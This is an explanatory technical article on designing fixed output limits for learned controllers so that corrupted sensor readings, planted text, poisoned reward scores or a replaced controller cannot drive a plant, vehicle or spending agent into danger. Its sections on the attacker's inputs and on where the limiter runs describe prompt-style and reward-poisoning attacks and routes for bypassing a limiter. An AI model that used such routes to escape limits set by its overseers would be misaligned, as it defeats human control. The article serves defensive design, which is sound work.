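# Bounding the output of an AI controller against adversarial inputs and feedback

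## What is being limited, and against whom

An output limit is a cap on the actions that an automatic controller can carry out. The cap stays fixed whatever readings, instructions or training the controller receives, so someone who corrupts them cannot push the actions past it. Machines already have physical caps, such as a pump's maximum flow or an engine's maximum torque. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) proposes setting tighter caps than the hardware requires, so that an attacker who has gained access to a vehicle or a plant still cannot bring it into a dangerous state. The same idea applies to controllers built by machine learning, which give attackers more ways to interfere, and to software that spends money.

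### The control loop

In a water tank with a valve on its inlet pipe, a sensor reports the water level and a program sets how far the valve opens. Water flows in, and the sensor reports the new level. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a US government handbook on protecting industrial equipment, describes a control loop as sensors that measure a process, a controller that computes a command from the measurements and a target, and actuators such as valves, switches and motors that act on the process. In the tank example, the program is the controller, the valve is the actuator, and the tank with its water is the controlled system. The level readings are measurement feedback.

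The controller in this example is a learned one, such as a neural network. Its rule came from training, whereas in an ordinary waterworks an engineer writes the rule by hand, for instance "open the valve in proportion to the shortfall". The operators also keep training the controller. At the end of each day they give it a score, called training feedback, which is high if the water level stayed near the target and low if the tank ran dry or nearly spilled. A training program then adjusts the network so that it scores better.

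An attacker can falsify either kind of feedback. A false level reading changes the next action, and in a simple controller the harm stops when the true readings return. But a false score changes the rule the controller uses to choose all later actions, so the damage can continue after the attacker loses access.

### Saturation

Let *u* be the controller's command, counted as a change from the valve's usual flow, and let *U* be the largest change the designer permits in either direction. A limiter is a component that sits between the command and the valve and computes

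sat(*u*) = max(−*U*, min(*u*, *U*)).

Engineers call this saturation: the signal passes unchanged up to the limit and stays at the limit beyond it.

*DARIA* (Giraldo, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues, 2020) explains the security use of such a limit with a valve much like this one. If an attacker can overflow the tank with a valve that passes 0 to 470 litres per second, but not with one that passes 0 to 330, fitting the smaller valve secures the tank. Suppose the smaller valve normally runs at 165 litres per second, so *U* is 165.

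- The controller commands +40. The smaller of 40 and 165 is 40, and the larger of −165 and 40 is again 40. The command passes unchanged and the flow is 205 litres per second.
- The controller commands +900. The smaller of 900 and 165 is 165, which is also the result. The valve is fully open, at 330 litres per second. A command of nine million would have done the same.
- The controller commands −300. The inner step leaves −300, and the larger of −165 and −300 is −165. The valve is shut.

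(A valve whose usual flow is not in the middle of its range needs a separate lower and upper bound in place of −*U* and *U*. Nothing else changes.)

Every executed action is guaranteed to lie between −*U* and *U*. This follows from the arithmetic alone for every number *u*, so it requires no assumption about how the controller computed its command or whether the controller is any good.

For the same reason, the guarantee is narrow. The limiter keeps a command within the range but does not ensure that the command is correct. The range includes both a shut valve and a fully open one, and either can be wrong at a given moment. If a town's tank runs dry during a fire, it does not help that the valve never exceeded 330 litres per second. In some systems, inaction alone does harm. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues point out that an unstable system, one that moves away from its target unless corrected,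 does so without bound under any input that does not stabilise it.

The guarantee for single actions also does not extend to sequences of them. Giraldo and colleagues simulated four vehicles driving in a row at 30 metres per second, two metres apart. The attacker sets extra acceleration for the first and last vehicles and tries to make the middle two collide. With a limit of 4 m/s², the attacker can brake the front vehicle and accelerate the rear one, and the crash happens within two seconds. With a limit of 2.3 m/s², this obvious attack fails even if it lasts longer, so a designer who tested only that attack would have approved the limit as safe. But optimisation software found a sequence within the same limit in which the rear vehicle accelerates, brakes and accelerates again. The oscillation builds up along the row, and the middle vehicles collide after 80 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

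This can also happen in systems other than vehicles in a row. In *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019) studied systems in which the legitimate command and the attacker's addition together always stay within a hard limit. They derived a condition under which it is impossible to keep the system within its permitted states against every such attack. The condition depends on three quantities: how strongly the system amplifies its own deviations from one step to the next, how large the range of inputs is compared with the range of permitted states, and what share of the input range the attacker can use. A designer therefore has to work out which states any sequence of permitted actions could reach (the reachable set), and may also need to cap how fast the output changes or its total over a period.

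### What an attacker may corrupt

NIST's list of possible incidents in industrial plants includes unauthorised changes to commands, false information sent to operators, and modified or infected control software. Its list of threat sources includes hostile governments, disgruntled employees, and human error. The vulnerabilities of a learned controller fall into four groups.

- Sensor readings. If the level sensor reports a half-empty tank when the tank is full, a perfectly sound controller will open the valve.
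- Text that the system reads. A controller built on a language model might take in work orders, maintenance notes or weather bulletins. Someone who can add a line to one of them, claiming for example that the tank now has higher walls, may change what the controller does without touching any sensor.
- Rewards or ratings. An attacker with access to the scoring screen gives good marks on the days when the level ran high. The controller learns to run the tank fuller, and each day's change may be too small for anyone to notice.
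- The controller itself. The attacker replaces the program, alters the numbers stored in the neural network, or intercepts the commands on their way out. At this point the quality of the original controller no longer matters.

A defence against one of these groups usually does not protect against the others. Giraldo and colleagues criticize resilient estimation for this. The technique discards suspicious sensor readings and substitutes predicted ones, which works when the attacker has falsified the readings but not when the attacker has taken over the control algorithm, because the algorithm then misuses correct estimates.

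A limit placed after the controller covers all four groups. The corrupted sensor, the planted sentence, the false score and the substituted program can change only *u*, the number that enters the limiter. For every *u*, the formula returns a value between −*U* and *U*, and the valve responds only to that value. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues build their analysis on this observation, and their model covers any attack that directly or indirectly reaches the signal to the actuator. It therefore also covers malfunctions with no attacker, including those of a learned controller.

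The same reasoning removes the need to guess the attacker's method. Much of the earlier research that Giraldo and colleagues review assumed a fixed attack pattern, such as adding a constant to a signal, delaying it or replaying an old recording, and tested a defence against that pattern. Their own attacker may pick any permitted value at every moment. They simulated four connected tanks and two pumps under four attacks: a constant bias on the pump commands, random pump commands, a growing distortion of the level readings, and a sequence computed to cause an overflow. With the pumps' full range of 0 to 12 volts, the bias and the computed sequence made tanks overflow. When the researchers narrowed the range to about 1.5 volts either side of each pump's usual setting, none of the four attacks caused an overflow, and a search through sequences of up to 5,000 steps found no attack that would.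 The distorted readings had done little even with the full range, so the simulation is weak evidence about sensor attacks. For those, the case depends on the argument about *u*, which seems to me independent of any simulation.

All of this assumes that the limiter is intact. It does not apply to an attacker who can rewrite *U* or drive the valve from a point beyond the limiter. Giraldo and colleagues say that a limit can be physical, as with the smaller valve, or implemented in software. They also warn that attackers may target a limit that software adjusts during an attack.

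In at least one real case, an actuator's own range kept an attack harmless. On 7 April 2025, intruders took over the controls of a dam at Bremanger in western Norway. According to heise online's *Cyberattack*, they got in through a web-accessible control panel with a weak password and opened the valves fully. WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) puts the flow at 497 litres per second above the required minimum, in a riverbed that officials said could take 20,000. The intruders had full command of the controls, but the most they could add was about a fortieth of what the river could carry. The flow went on for four hours before anyone noticed. Adomaitis, reporting for Reuters, adds that no one was injured and that the head of Norway's security police blamed Russian hackers. No AI was involved, and none of these accounts suggests that anyone had sized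 the valves with hackers in mind.

### Range and sensitivity

"How far can an attacker move the output?" has two meanings, and a controller can do well on one and badly on the other. The range is the set of values that the output can take at all. Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a given change in the input. A sensitivity bound is a number *L* such that, for any two inputs *x* and *y*, the outputs *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) satisfy

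|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* · |*x* − *y*|.

Suppose the target level is 300 centimetres. One controller opens the valve fully when the reading is below 300 and shuts it otherwise. Its output always stays between −165 and +165, but near the target, a one-millimetre error in the reading can switch the valve between fully open and shut. Another controller commands 2 litres per second for each centimetre of shortfall. A one-centimetre error changes its command by only 2 litres per second, but the command has no limit, so a reading that is 1,000 centimetres too low changes it by 2,000 litres per second, about six times what the valve can pass.

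A limiter fixes the range of a controller's output but does little to reduce its sensitivity. It passes on changes within the limits at full size and blocks changes beyond them, so it never makes the controller more sensitive. An attacker can still push the output from the legitimate command to either limit. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) models an attack as a bias added to the controller's command, with the sum confined to what the actuators can deliver. If the controller rightly commands +100 in the tank example, the attacker can add at most 65 but can subtract as much as 265. The widest possible swing is 2*U*, or 330 litres per second, and a very sensitive controller may swing that far in response to a tiny falsehood in the data it receives.

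A sensitivity bound limits how much a small falsehood in the input can change the controller's output. It offers much less protection against an attacker who can replace a reading outright, because that attacker can make the change in the input as large as they like. The bound is also a property of the controller, so it is lost if the attacker swaps in a different controller, and further training can weaken it unless the training method preserves it. For text, even defining a small change is hard, since adding one "not" can reverse an instruction.

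### Filters and off switches

An output filter checks each proposed action by its content or by the current state of the controlled system, and then passes, alters or blocks it. A filter on the tank might block further opening of the valve once the level is above 380 centimetres, while still allowing a large flow into an empty tank. But that rule depends on the level reading. Giraldo and colleagues object that safety controllers that act on the system's state depend on trustworthy sensor readings at every step, whereas a fixed limit on the actuator does not.

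An off switch ends the controller's influence and, if the design is sound, leaves the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no harm when left uncontrolled. For the tank, that might be a shut inlet valve, if the town has another supply. NIST asks that industrial systems be able to detect unsafe conditions and trigger actions that make them safe. An off switch depends on that detection, which took four hours at Bremanger.

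## Setting the limit from the harm to be prevented

A designer who has to decide how low to set a limit can start from the harm and work backwards. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues and Giraldo and colleagues, two teams with several members in common, follow the same procedure:

1. Name the dangerous states, such as every state in which a tank is full to the brim.
2. Assume that the attacker chooses every action, and that only the limit restrains the choice.
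3. Compute the reachable set under that assumption.
4. If that set contains a dangerous state, lower the limit and compute the set again.

The aim is to find the highest limit that passes. A limit of zero would pass too, but then nobody could operate the system.

The procedure excludes only the dangers someone has listed. Both teams describe each danger by a flat boundary, such as "level at or above 20 centimetres" or "gap between two vehicles at or below zero". If nobody lists a tank running dry, the procedure may return a limit that permits it.

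### A case small enough to do by hand

Let *x* be the distance of a tank's level from its target, and *u* the action, with *U* the largest action in either direction. The level starts on target, so *x*(0) = 0, and then follows the rule

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), with |*u*(*t*)| ≤ *U*.

The number *a* is the share of a deviation that remains after one step if nobody acts. In a tank with an open outlet, *a* lies between 0 and 1, because a higher level pushes water out faster and the excess drains away.

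An attacker who wants *x* as large as possible does best by choosing *U* every time. After one action *x* is *U*, after two it is *U* + *aU*, and after *t* actions it is

*U* · (1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^(*t*−1)) = *U* · (1 − *a*^*t*) / (1 − *a*).

This is always less than *U*/(1 − *a*). The same holds in the other direction, so |*x*| stays below *U*/(1 − *a*) for ever.

With *a* = 0.9 and *U* = 1, the bound is 10. If the danger begins at 8, a limit of *U* = 1 is too high, because the attacker pushes *x* past 8 with the sixteenth action. With *U* = 0.8, the bound is 8, which *x* approaches but never reaches, so the limit can be at most 0.8.

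A lower limit slows the honest controller. To raise the level by 5, it needs seven steps with *U* = 1 and ten with *U* = 0.8.

Any other disturbance to the system uses part of the same allowance. If rain can add up to 0.2 per step, the bound becomes (*U* + 0.2)/(1 − *a*), and *U* must be reduced to 0.6.

When *a* = 1, deviations do not fade. They add up, and after *t* steps the attacker has moved the level by *t* · *U*. A limit of 0.8 lets the level reach 8 after 10 steps, and a limit of 0.01 lets it get there after 800. No constant size limit protects such a system for ever, although a low one buys time in which somebody may notice. A tank from which a town draws the same amount at every level is a system of this kind. It needs a cap on the total as well, or some other mechanism that removes the excess. (If *a* is greater than 1, the system is unstable.)

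The worst attack is easy to guess with one variable but may not be with several, as the oscillating attack on the row of vehicles showed. The designer therefore needs a method that covers every sequence without listing them all.

### Enclosing the reachable set

Both teams write the system as *x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*). The state *x* is a list of numbers, such as four water levels, and *u* is a list of actions, one for each actuator. The table of numbers *A* describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and the table *B* describes how each actuator changes it.

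Giraldo and colleagues note that nobody can compute the exact reachable set in practice, because it includes the results of infinitely long sequences. Both teams therefore compute an ellipsoid (an oval in two dimensions, a stretched or flattened ball in three) that encloses it. If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous states, neither does the reachable set.

The states *x* where *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid around the target. *V* is zero at the target and grows outwards, and the matrix *P* sets how fast it grows in each direction. A program then searches for a *P* and limits *U*₁, *U*₂, … that satisfy four constraints.

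- *V* must grow in every direction. Otherwise the shape would not close, and it would enclose nothing.
- No permitted action may lead out of the ellipsoid. The program enforces this by requiring, for every state and every action, that *V*(next state) ≤ *w* · *V*(present state) + (1 − *w*) · (the mean of *uᵢ*²/*Uᵢ*² over all actuators), where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. For permitted actions the mean is at most 1. If *V* is at most 1 now, the right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers that are both at most 1, so *V* is at most 1 at the next step too. The argument then repeats for the step after that.
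- The ellipsoid may not cross the boundary of any listed danger.
- No new limit may exceed what the hardware can deliver.

Among all the solutions, the program picks the one with the smallest sum of 1/*Uᵢ*², which favours high limits.

This gives the right answer for the one-variable tank. With *a* = 0.9, take *w* = 0.9 and *V*(*x*) = (*x*/10*U*)². These satisfy the second constraint, and the ellipsoid is the interval from −10*U* to 10*U*. For 8 to lie outside it, *U* can be at most 0.8, the same limit as before.

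For a fixed *w*, the search is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can reliably find the best solution. If *w* and *P* were both free, their product would make the problem non-convex, so the researchers solve it separately for many fixed values of *w*.

Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small system with two variables and two actuators, whose hardware limits are 2.83 and 3.16. Lowering the limits to 2.75 and 2.27 excluded one danger, as did setting both to 2.43, so the designer has some freedom in choosing which actuator to restrict more. Excluding a second danger as well lowered the limits to 1.33 and 0.87. In 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each with the equal limits, the states reached nearly filled the ellipse, which suggests that the limits were little stricter than necessary in this example.

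### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Giraldo and colleagues combine the ellipsoid with a search for attacks. The designer chooses a number of steps and a dangerous end state, then uses optimisation software to look for a permitted sequence of actions that leads there. If the software finds one, that sequence is an attack and the limit is unsafe. If it finds none, the designer knows only that this end state cannot be reached in that many steps. In the one-variable tank with *U* = 1, a search up to 15 steps finds no attack, but 16 steps are enough to reach the dangerous state.

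The ellipsoid has the opposite weakness, because it may include states that the system can never reach. If it contains no dangerous states, the limit is safe against every attack sequence, whatever its length. An overlap with the dangerous states doesn't prove that an attack is possible, but Giraldo and colleagues still lower the limit because they cannot rule one out.

The more closely the ellipsoid fits, the less often this reduces performance without improving safety. Hashemi and Ruths (2020) studied a related problem, attacks kept small enough to escape an anomaly detector. They computed ellipsoids from geometric sums, like the one used above for one variable, and these were much more exact than ellipsoids from convex optimisation. Some limits designed by convex optimisation are therefore probably lower than they need to be, though this result doesn't show by how much.

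### The four tanks

In the four-tank simulation of Giraldo and colleagues, each pump fills one lower tank and an upper tank that drains into the other lower tank, so either pump can raise both lower levels. Every tank is 20 centimetres high, and the water in the lower ones is normally 12 centimetres deep. The pumps normally run at 8.6 and 3.2 volts.

The researchers listed any tank overflowing as a danger, and the optimisation returned limits of ±1.48 volts around the first pump's normal setting and ±1.65 volts around the second's. The first pump's voltage can then vary only between 7.12 and 10.08 volts and the second's between 1.55 and 4.85, so each keeps about a quarter of its original 12-volt range.

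The search that found no attack within these limits covered only sequences that bring both lower tanks exactly to the brim at the same final step. It could have missed an attack that overflows only one of them, so the claim of safety has to rest on the ellipsoid.

The theorem uses the mean over all actuators, as described above, but the paper's printed program for calculating the ellipsoid mistakenly omits the division by the number of actuators. With two pumps, the program returns limits about 1.4 times as high as the theorem allows. Restoring the division corrects the error.

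The tank limits themselves pass a simpler check. Increasing the flow from either pump never lowers the level in any tank, so the worst attack is to hold both pumps at their upper limits indefinitely. In the linear model, the first lower tank then settles at about 18.95 centimetres, which is safe.

But water drains through a hole in a real tank at a rate proportional to the square root of the depth, so the outflow rises more slowly than the linear model assumes. With this rule and the paper's dimensions, the first tank settles at about 19.9 centimetres, less than a millimetre below the brim. If both pumps delivered 1 per cent more than their rating, the attack would succeed. An engineer using these limits on real equipment would want to add a margin.

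### The four vehicles

Each vehicle in the simulated row has an on-board controller that measures the distance to its neighbours and keeps it steady. A separate cooperative system sends an extra acceleration by radio, which the attacker falsifies. The limit applies only to this extra acceleration.

| Limit | Constant braking in front and acceleration behind | Attack found by optimisation | Ellipsoid |
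|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | crash within 2 seconds | not needed | overlaps the danger |
| 2.3 m/s² | no crash | crash after 8 seconds, by oscillation | overlaps the danger |
| 1.58 m/s² | no crash | the attack from the row above, cut to the new limit, causes no crash | touches the danger without crossing it |

The last limit, 1.58 m/s², came from the optimisation. The old attack fails when clipped to this limit, which is weak evidence of safety because a more effective sequence might exist. The ellipsoid rules out all such sequences. The results do not show whether limits between 1.58 and 2.3 m/s² are safe, since the method did not prove any of them safe and the researchers report no attack on any of them.

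The figure of 1.58 holds only for an attacker who controls two vehicles. An attacker who could also falsify the radio commands to the middle pair would have four inputs, and the designer would have to repeat the calculation with all four.

The paper uses the symbol γ in two ways, which matters to anyone reusing its numbers. In the theory and the tank example, γ is the square of the limit, so γ = 2.19 means a limit of 1.48 volts. In the vehicle example, γ = 1.58 m/s² is used as the limit itself. If it were a square there too, the limit would be about 1.26 m/s².

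The earlier simulation by Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues shows how much the limit can need to be reduced. Three vehicles travelled at 60 kilometres per hour, one metre apart, with the added acceleration initially limited to about 1 m/s². False commands after 25 seconds made two of the vehicles collide. The safe limits were 0.17 m/s² for the first and last vehicles and 0.22 m/s² for the middle one. With these limits, the same kind of attack caused no collision, but the vehicles took longer to reach their intended speeds and distances.

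### Learned controllers

Neither team tested a learned controller. The proof does not need such a test, because the four constraints involve only the controlled system, the limits and the dangers, not the controller. The limiter turns any commands from a neural network into a permitted sequence of actions, and the ellipsoid encloses the results of all such sequences.

This works only if all the learned controller's commands pass through the limit and the rest of the system behaves as the model assumes. In both vehicle studies, the rest of the system includes the on-board distance controller, which acts outside the limit and whose effect is part of *A*. A constant limit can work there only because this controller keeps pulling the gaps back towards their target. Without it, a difference in speed would keep widening or closing a gap, much as in the tank with *a* = 1. The calculated limit is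 no longer justified if an attacker falsifies the distance readings that the on-board controller uses, or if a designer replaces that controller with a neural network.

Tests of a learned controller would still be useful, because a network trained with the pumps' full range may do its job badly when limited to a quarter of that range, and the proof does not cover how well it performs.

### A safe start and a slower system

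Both proofs start the system at its target, but the second constraint keeps the system inside the ellipsoid from any start inside it. However, a starting state that satisfies the safety condition is not enough to prevent harm later. Two vehicles may be a metre apart and closing so fast that no permitted braking can prevent a collision. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, when inputs are bounded, a state can satisfy the safety condition even though every permitted input eventually leads to a violation.

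A lower limit can create more such states, because it restricts the controller's corrections as well as the attack. If a disturbance has another cause, such as a burst pipe or an obstacle on the road, the honest controller may no longer have enough force to correct it. A designer therefore has to establish by other means that the system is inside the ellipsoid when the limit takes effect, and allow for disturbances that do not pass through the actuators.

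Giraldo and colleagues concede that their limits may make a system slow to respond. They say this was not a problem in their two cases but that systems that need fast responses may not tolerate it. In some systems, the limits may even prevent the system from reaching states that normal operation requires. A 2018 follow-up, *Constraining Attackers and Enabling Operators via Actuation Limits*, addresses this by designing limits for which the reachable set includes the desired operating states but still excludes the dangerous ones.

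Sometimes no limit will do both, and the designer has to change the system. *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems* gives an example from a widely used testbed for control-system security. The testbed's original configuration was vulnerable to an attack on a single actuator. The researchers modified the control system until they could prove it secure against arbitrary false commands to any one actuator, though not to several at once.

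Hashemi and Ruths found in *Co-design for Resilience and Performance* that small concessions in performance can greatly shrink the set of states an attacker can reach with false sensor readings. But they adjusted how strongly the controller and its state estimator respond to the readings, and did not lower any limits. The much deeper cuts in the vehicle studies suggest that fixed limits can reduce performance more.

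### Larger and nonlinear systems

The optimisation problem in Giraldo and colleagues' method can become too large to solve. It has *n*(*n*+1)/2 + *m* unknowns for *n* state variables and *m* actuators, which makes 12 for the tanks and 30 for the vehicles. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the computing time for this type of optimisation grows at least with the cube of the number of state variables. It gives the Swedish power grid, with about 3,100 state variables, as an example of a system that is too large. By the formula above, the grid would have about 4.8 million unknowns. Giraldo and colleagues write that their method can easily handle large systems because the designer solves the problem only once, before the system goes into operation, but this does not help if the computer cannot finish the calculation.

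The review also finds that most methods for measuring security assume a linear system. For nonlinear systems, Giraldo and colleagues suggest switching between several linear models, each valid around a different operating point, but they did not carry this out.

Two recent works go further using different methods. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) adds a controller that keeps a system within a safe set while some of its sensors and actuators are under attack. The method applies to systems with nonlinear effects whose graph lies between two straight lines, and the added controller depends on other sensors and actuators that the attacker cannot touch.

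*Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) looks for conditions under which a grid with many inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to it, keeps its voltage in the safe range for all permitted combinations of false readings, false commands and disturbances. Its model uses squared voltages, which depend linearly on the inverters' output, so linear methods remain usable. The paper also points out that the inverter's capacity limit has to apply to the command after the attacker's addition, because checking only the original command would miss the attack.

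### Limits that tighten near danger

A constant limit has to be low enough for the worst moment, and it stays that low at all other times. Giraldo and colleagues suggest, as future work, leaving the actuators unconstrained while the system is far from danger and constraining them more as it gets closer.

In the one-variable tank with *a* = 0.9 and danger at 8, such a rule would permit any upward action below 8 − 0.9*x*. At the target, *x* = 0, it allows actions of almost 8, about ten times the constant limit. At *x* = 7 it allows actions up to 1.7, and the limit falls to 0.8 only as *x* approaches 8. A similar rule, which permits only actions below 8 − *x*, protects the tank with *a* = 1, for which no constant limit is enough.

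Control theorists have well-developed tools for such rules. *Construction of Universal Safe Stabilizing Formulas with Weighted Centroid Methodology* (2026) treats a fixed set of permitted inputs as the simplest case of a set that varies with the state. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) uses an algorithm that pairs each state with its safe inputs, those for which every possible next state remains in the safe set. The algorithm works in rounds because a state left with no safe inputs must itself be avoided, which may rule out inputs in other states. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, it is difficult to compute a set in which a controller can always keep a nonlinear system with input limits.

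The greater freedom requires trusting the sensors. If the true *x* is 7 and an attacker makes the sensor report 0, the rule permits an action of almost 8, and the level rises to more than 14. The constant limit of 0.8 would have kept it to 7.1. A limit that varies with the state is an output filter, and it protects against false readings only as far as the designer can protect the readings.

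## Building the limiter and putting it out of the attacker's reach

Once a designer has calculated a limit, some component has to enforce it at all times. The attacker must not be able to disable that component, change its numbers or bypass it. The rule is usually only a few lines of code, so most of the security depends on where that code runs and who can rewrite it.

### Forms of limiter

The hard clamp is the saturation function described earlier. It is easy to check because it needs no sensor and no memory of past commands. Its guarantee covers every number *u*, but not the value computers call "not a number", which results from operations such as zero divided by zero. Depending on the programming language and the order of the comparisons, a clamp may turn this value into one of the limits or pass it on. To prevent this, the limiter can check for the value before clamping and substitute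 a fixed command.

Smooth squashing replaces the sharp corners of the clamp with a curve:

*u* = centre + half-range · tanh(*z*).

Here *z* is the network's raw output, which can be any number, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For the valve that passes 0 to 330 litres per second, the centre and the half-range are both 165. A raw output of 0 gives a flow of 165 litres per second, 1 gives about 291, 3 gives about 329, and no raw output gives more than 330. Designers often build this curve into a learned controller because it always has some slope, which training can use to adjust the network, whereas a clamp is flat beyond the limit. However, squashing also distorts commands inside the range, especially near the ends.

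A rate limit caps the change from one action to the next. If *R* is the largest permitted change per step and *v* is the command that the limiter lets through, then

*v*(*t*) = *v*(*t*−1) + max(−*R*, min(*u*(*t*) − *v*(*t*−1), *R*)).

This gives a person or a monitor time to step in before the action becomes large, but it doesn't stop it from becoming large eventually.

Another form caps the deviation from a trusted baseline. A simple hand-written rule computes a baseline action *b*, and the learned controller may move it by at most *D*:

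*v* = *b* + max(−*D*, min(*u* − *b*, *D*)).

Suppose the baseline is the earlier rule of 2 litres per second for each centimetre of shortfall, and *D* is 20. With a shortfall of 20 centimetres the baseline is +40, so if a corrupted network outputs +900, the final command is +60. This allows a learned controller to improve on an old one without replacing it. But this baseline is unlimited, and a false level reading shifts both it and the permitted band, so the designer still needs to clamp the sum.

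A budget caps the total over a period. Programmers usually build it as a token bucket. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens per second until it is full. Every action uses up tokens in proportion to its size, and the limiter cuts any action for which there are too few. Over any period of *t* seconds, the total is therefore at most

*B* + *r* · *t*,

because the bucket can hold no more than *B* at the start of the period and can gain no more than *r* · *t* during it. The tokens can stand for litres of water, or for money that a software agent spends.

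### One attack through three caps

Suppose the tank's controller sends a command every ten seconds, and an attacker replaces five consecutive commands of +40 litres per second with +900. Suppose also that the valve is large enough to carry out +900, so that only the caps limit the flow. The clamp is at 165 and the rate limit is 30 per command. The budget counts water above the usual flow, with a bucket of 3,000 litres that refills at 50 litres per second.

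| Command | Clamp only | Rate limit only | Budget only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| +900 | 165 | 70 | 300 | 70 |
| +900 | 165 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| +900 | 165 | 130 | 50 | 130 |
| +900 | 165 | 160 | 50 | 150 |
| +900 | 165 | 190 | 50 | 50 |
| +40 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Extra water during the attack, in litres | 8,250 | 6,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The rate limit does better than the clamp over these 50 seconds but would do far worse over an hour. By itself it lets the flow climb to +900, which adds about 3.1 million litres in an hour, against 594,000 with the clamp and at most 183,000 with the budget. The honest controller, at a steady +40, would add 144,000 litres, so the budget limits the attacker to at most 39,000 litres more than ordinary operation. The rate limit also delays recovery, since the flow is still 160 when the honest command returns.

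A full bucket can empty at once, so the largest single burst can use the whole budget. An attacker can trigger it by waiting for a quiet period, when the bucket is full.

In the last column, the flow drops from 150 to 50 when the bucket runs out, although the rate limit allows a change of only 30. The limiter therefore has to break either the budget or the rate limit. If closing the valve suddenly could damage the pipes, the designer can make the limiter start closing it earlier, while enough tokens remain to lower the flow gradually.

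A refilling budget doesn't protect a tank in which deviations never fade (the case *a* = 1 from the previous section), because the total deviation it allows, *B* + *r* · *t*, keeps growing. For such a tank, *r* has to be zero and *B* no larger than the free space. Somebody can then refill the bucket by hand after checking the level in a way that the attacker can't falsify.

### Limits that change with conditions

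The rudder, the movable surface on an aircraft's tail fin, shows why designers accept limits that depend on a sensor. At a given angle, the force on the rudder grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. A pilot may need a large angle at low speed, for example to keep the aircraft straight after an engine failure, but the same angle could break the fin at high speed. Many airliners therefore have a limiter that reduces the rudder's travel as the measured airspeed rises.

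Suppose the fin can withstand 30 degrees of rudder at 150 knots. At 300 knots the force per degree is four times as large, so the limit has to be about 7.5 degrees. A constant limit would have to be set at 7.5 degrees, and at 150 knots the pilot would lose three quarters of the rudder when it might be needed most. A limit that varies with airspeed avoids that loss. But if the airspeed sensor reads 150 knots when the aircraft is flying at 300, the limiter allows 30 degrees, which puts four times as much force on the fin as it can withstand.

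Many cars have a similar weakness because their power steering has a parking mode that accepts much larger torques at low speed. A device that sends the steering computer a false speed reading of 5 miles per hour can make those torques available on a motorway.

To depend less on a single airspeed sensor, the limiter can use the highest reading from three. An attacker who falsifies only one of them can then tighten the limit but not loosen it. A tighter limit can make the aircraft sluggish, which is usually better than a broken fin, though not during an engine failure. If the limiter uses the middle reading instead, one false sensor can't move the limit beyond the range set by the other two. A constant outer clamp is worth keeping in either case because it still holds when all three readings are false.

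### Where the limiter runs

The same formula gives very different protection depending on its location.

| Location | What the attacker has to compromise | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the network, as a final squashing layer | The network's file or the program that runs it | Whoever replaces the controller also removes the limit |
| Separate software on the same computer | The controller, and then the limiter's program or memory | One flaw in the shared operating system may open both |
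| Separate processor | The second processor's software, or a path to the actuator that avoids it | More hardware, and the link between the two needs care |
| Hardware, such as a smaller valve or a mechanical stop | The equipment itself, usually in person | The limit is hard to change when needs change |

A squashing layer prevents false sensor readings from pushing its output out of range. It also prevents false training feedback from doing so, as long as training doesn't change the layer itself. It doesn't protect against an attacker who replaces the program with another one.

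If the limiter runs on a separate processor but the main computer can update that processor without further checks, an attacker who controls the main computer can install software that removes the limit. The second processor therefore has to verify any update itself, or accept updates only through a connector that somebody must physically reach. The main computer must also have no route to the actuator that bypasses the limiter, such as a second cable.

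Hardware limits can exist by luck. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that their test aircraft's ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, were too strong for their actuators to overload. At full force the actuator gave way and nothing broke. The stabilators, the movable tail surfaces, had no such protection, and a command that pushed them to their limit could damage the aircraft. The designer therefore has to check each actuator separately.

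### openpilot

openpilot is a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai that steers, accelerates and brakes a car with the help of a neural network. Its documentation, *Safety*, states two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake manual control immediately, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. And the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

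According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on the company's blog, the panda enforces both of them without involving the neural network. The panda is a small processor that connects openpilot to the car's internal data network. It keeps a variable that determines whether control messages may reach the car. Turning on cruise control sets the variable, and pressing the brake pedal must always clear it immediately. Another layer of code in the panda restricts what the permitted messages can contain. openpilot uses only the commands that the car's manufacturer designed for driver assistance, so the car's own safety limits also apply.

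An attacker who deceives the camera or replaces the neural network can get at most the strongest steering that both the panda and the car allow. To get more, the attacker has to change the panda's software or connect to the car's data network at some other point, and in the second case the car's own limits still apply. The blog post applies the same reasoning to well-meaning users, who may experiment with the models, the tuning and the main device provided they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone.

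The limit on steering follows two international standards for driver assistance, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. *Safety* translates it into a minimum of 0.9 seconds for the car to move one metre sideways at maximum actuation. If the sideways acceleration were constant, it would be about 2.5 m/s², and after two seconds the car would be nearly 5 metres off its path, which is more than the width of a lane. The limits for individual cars are in the project's code, under opendbc/safety.

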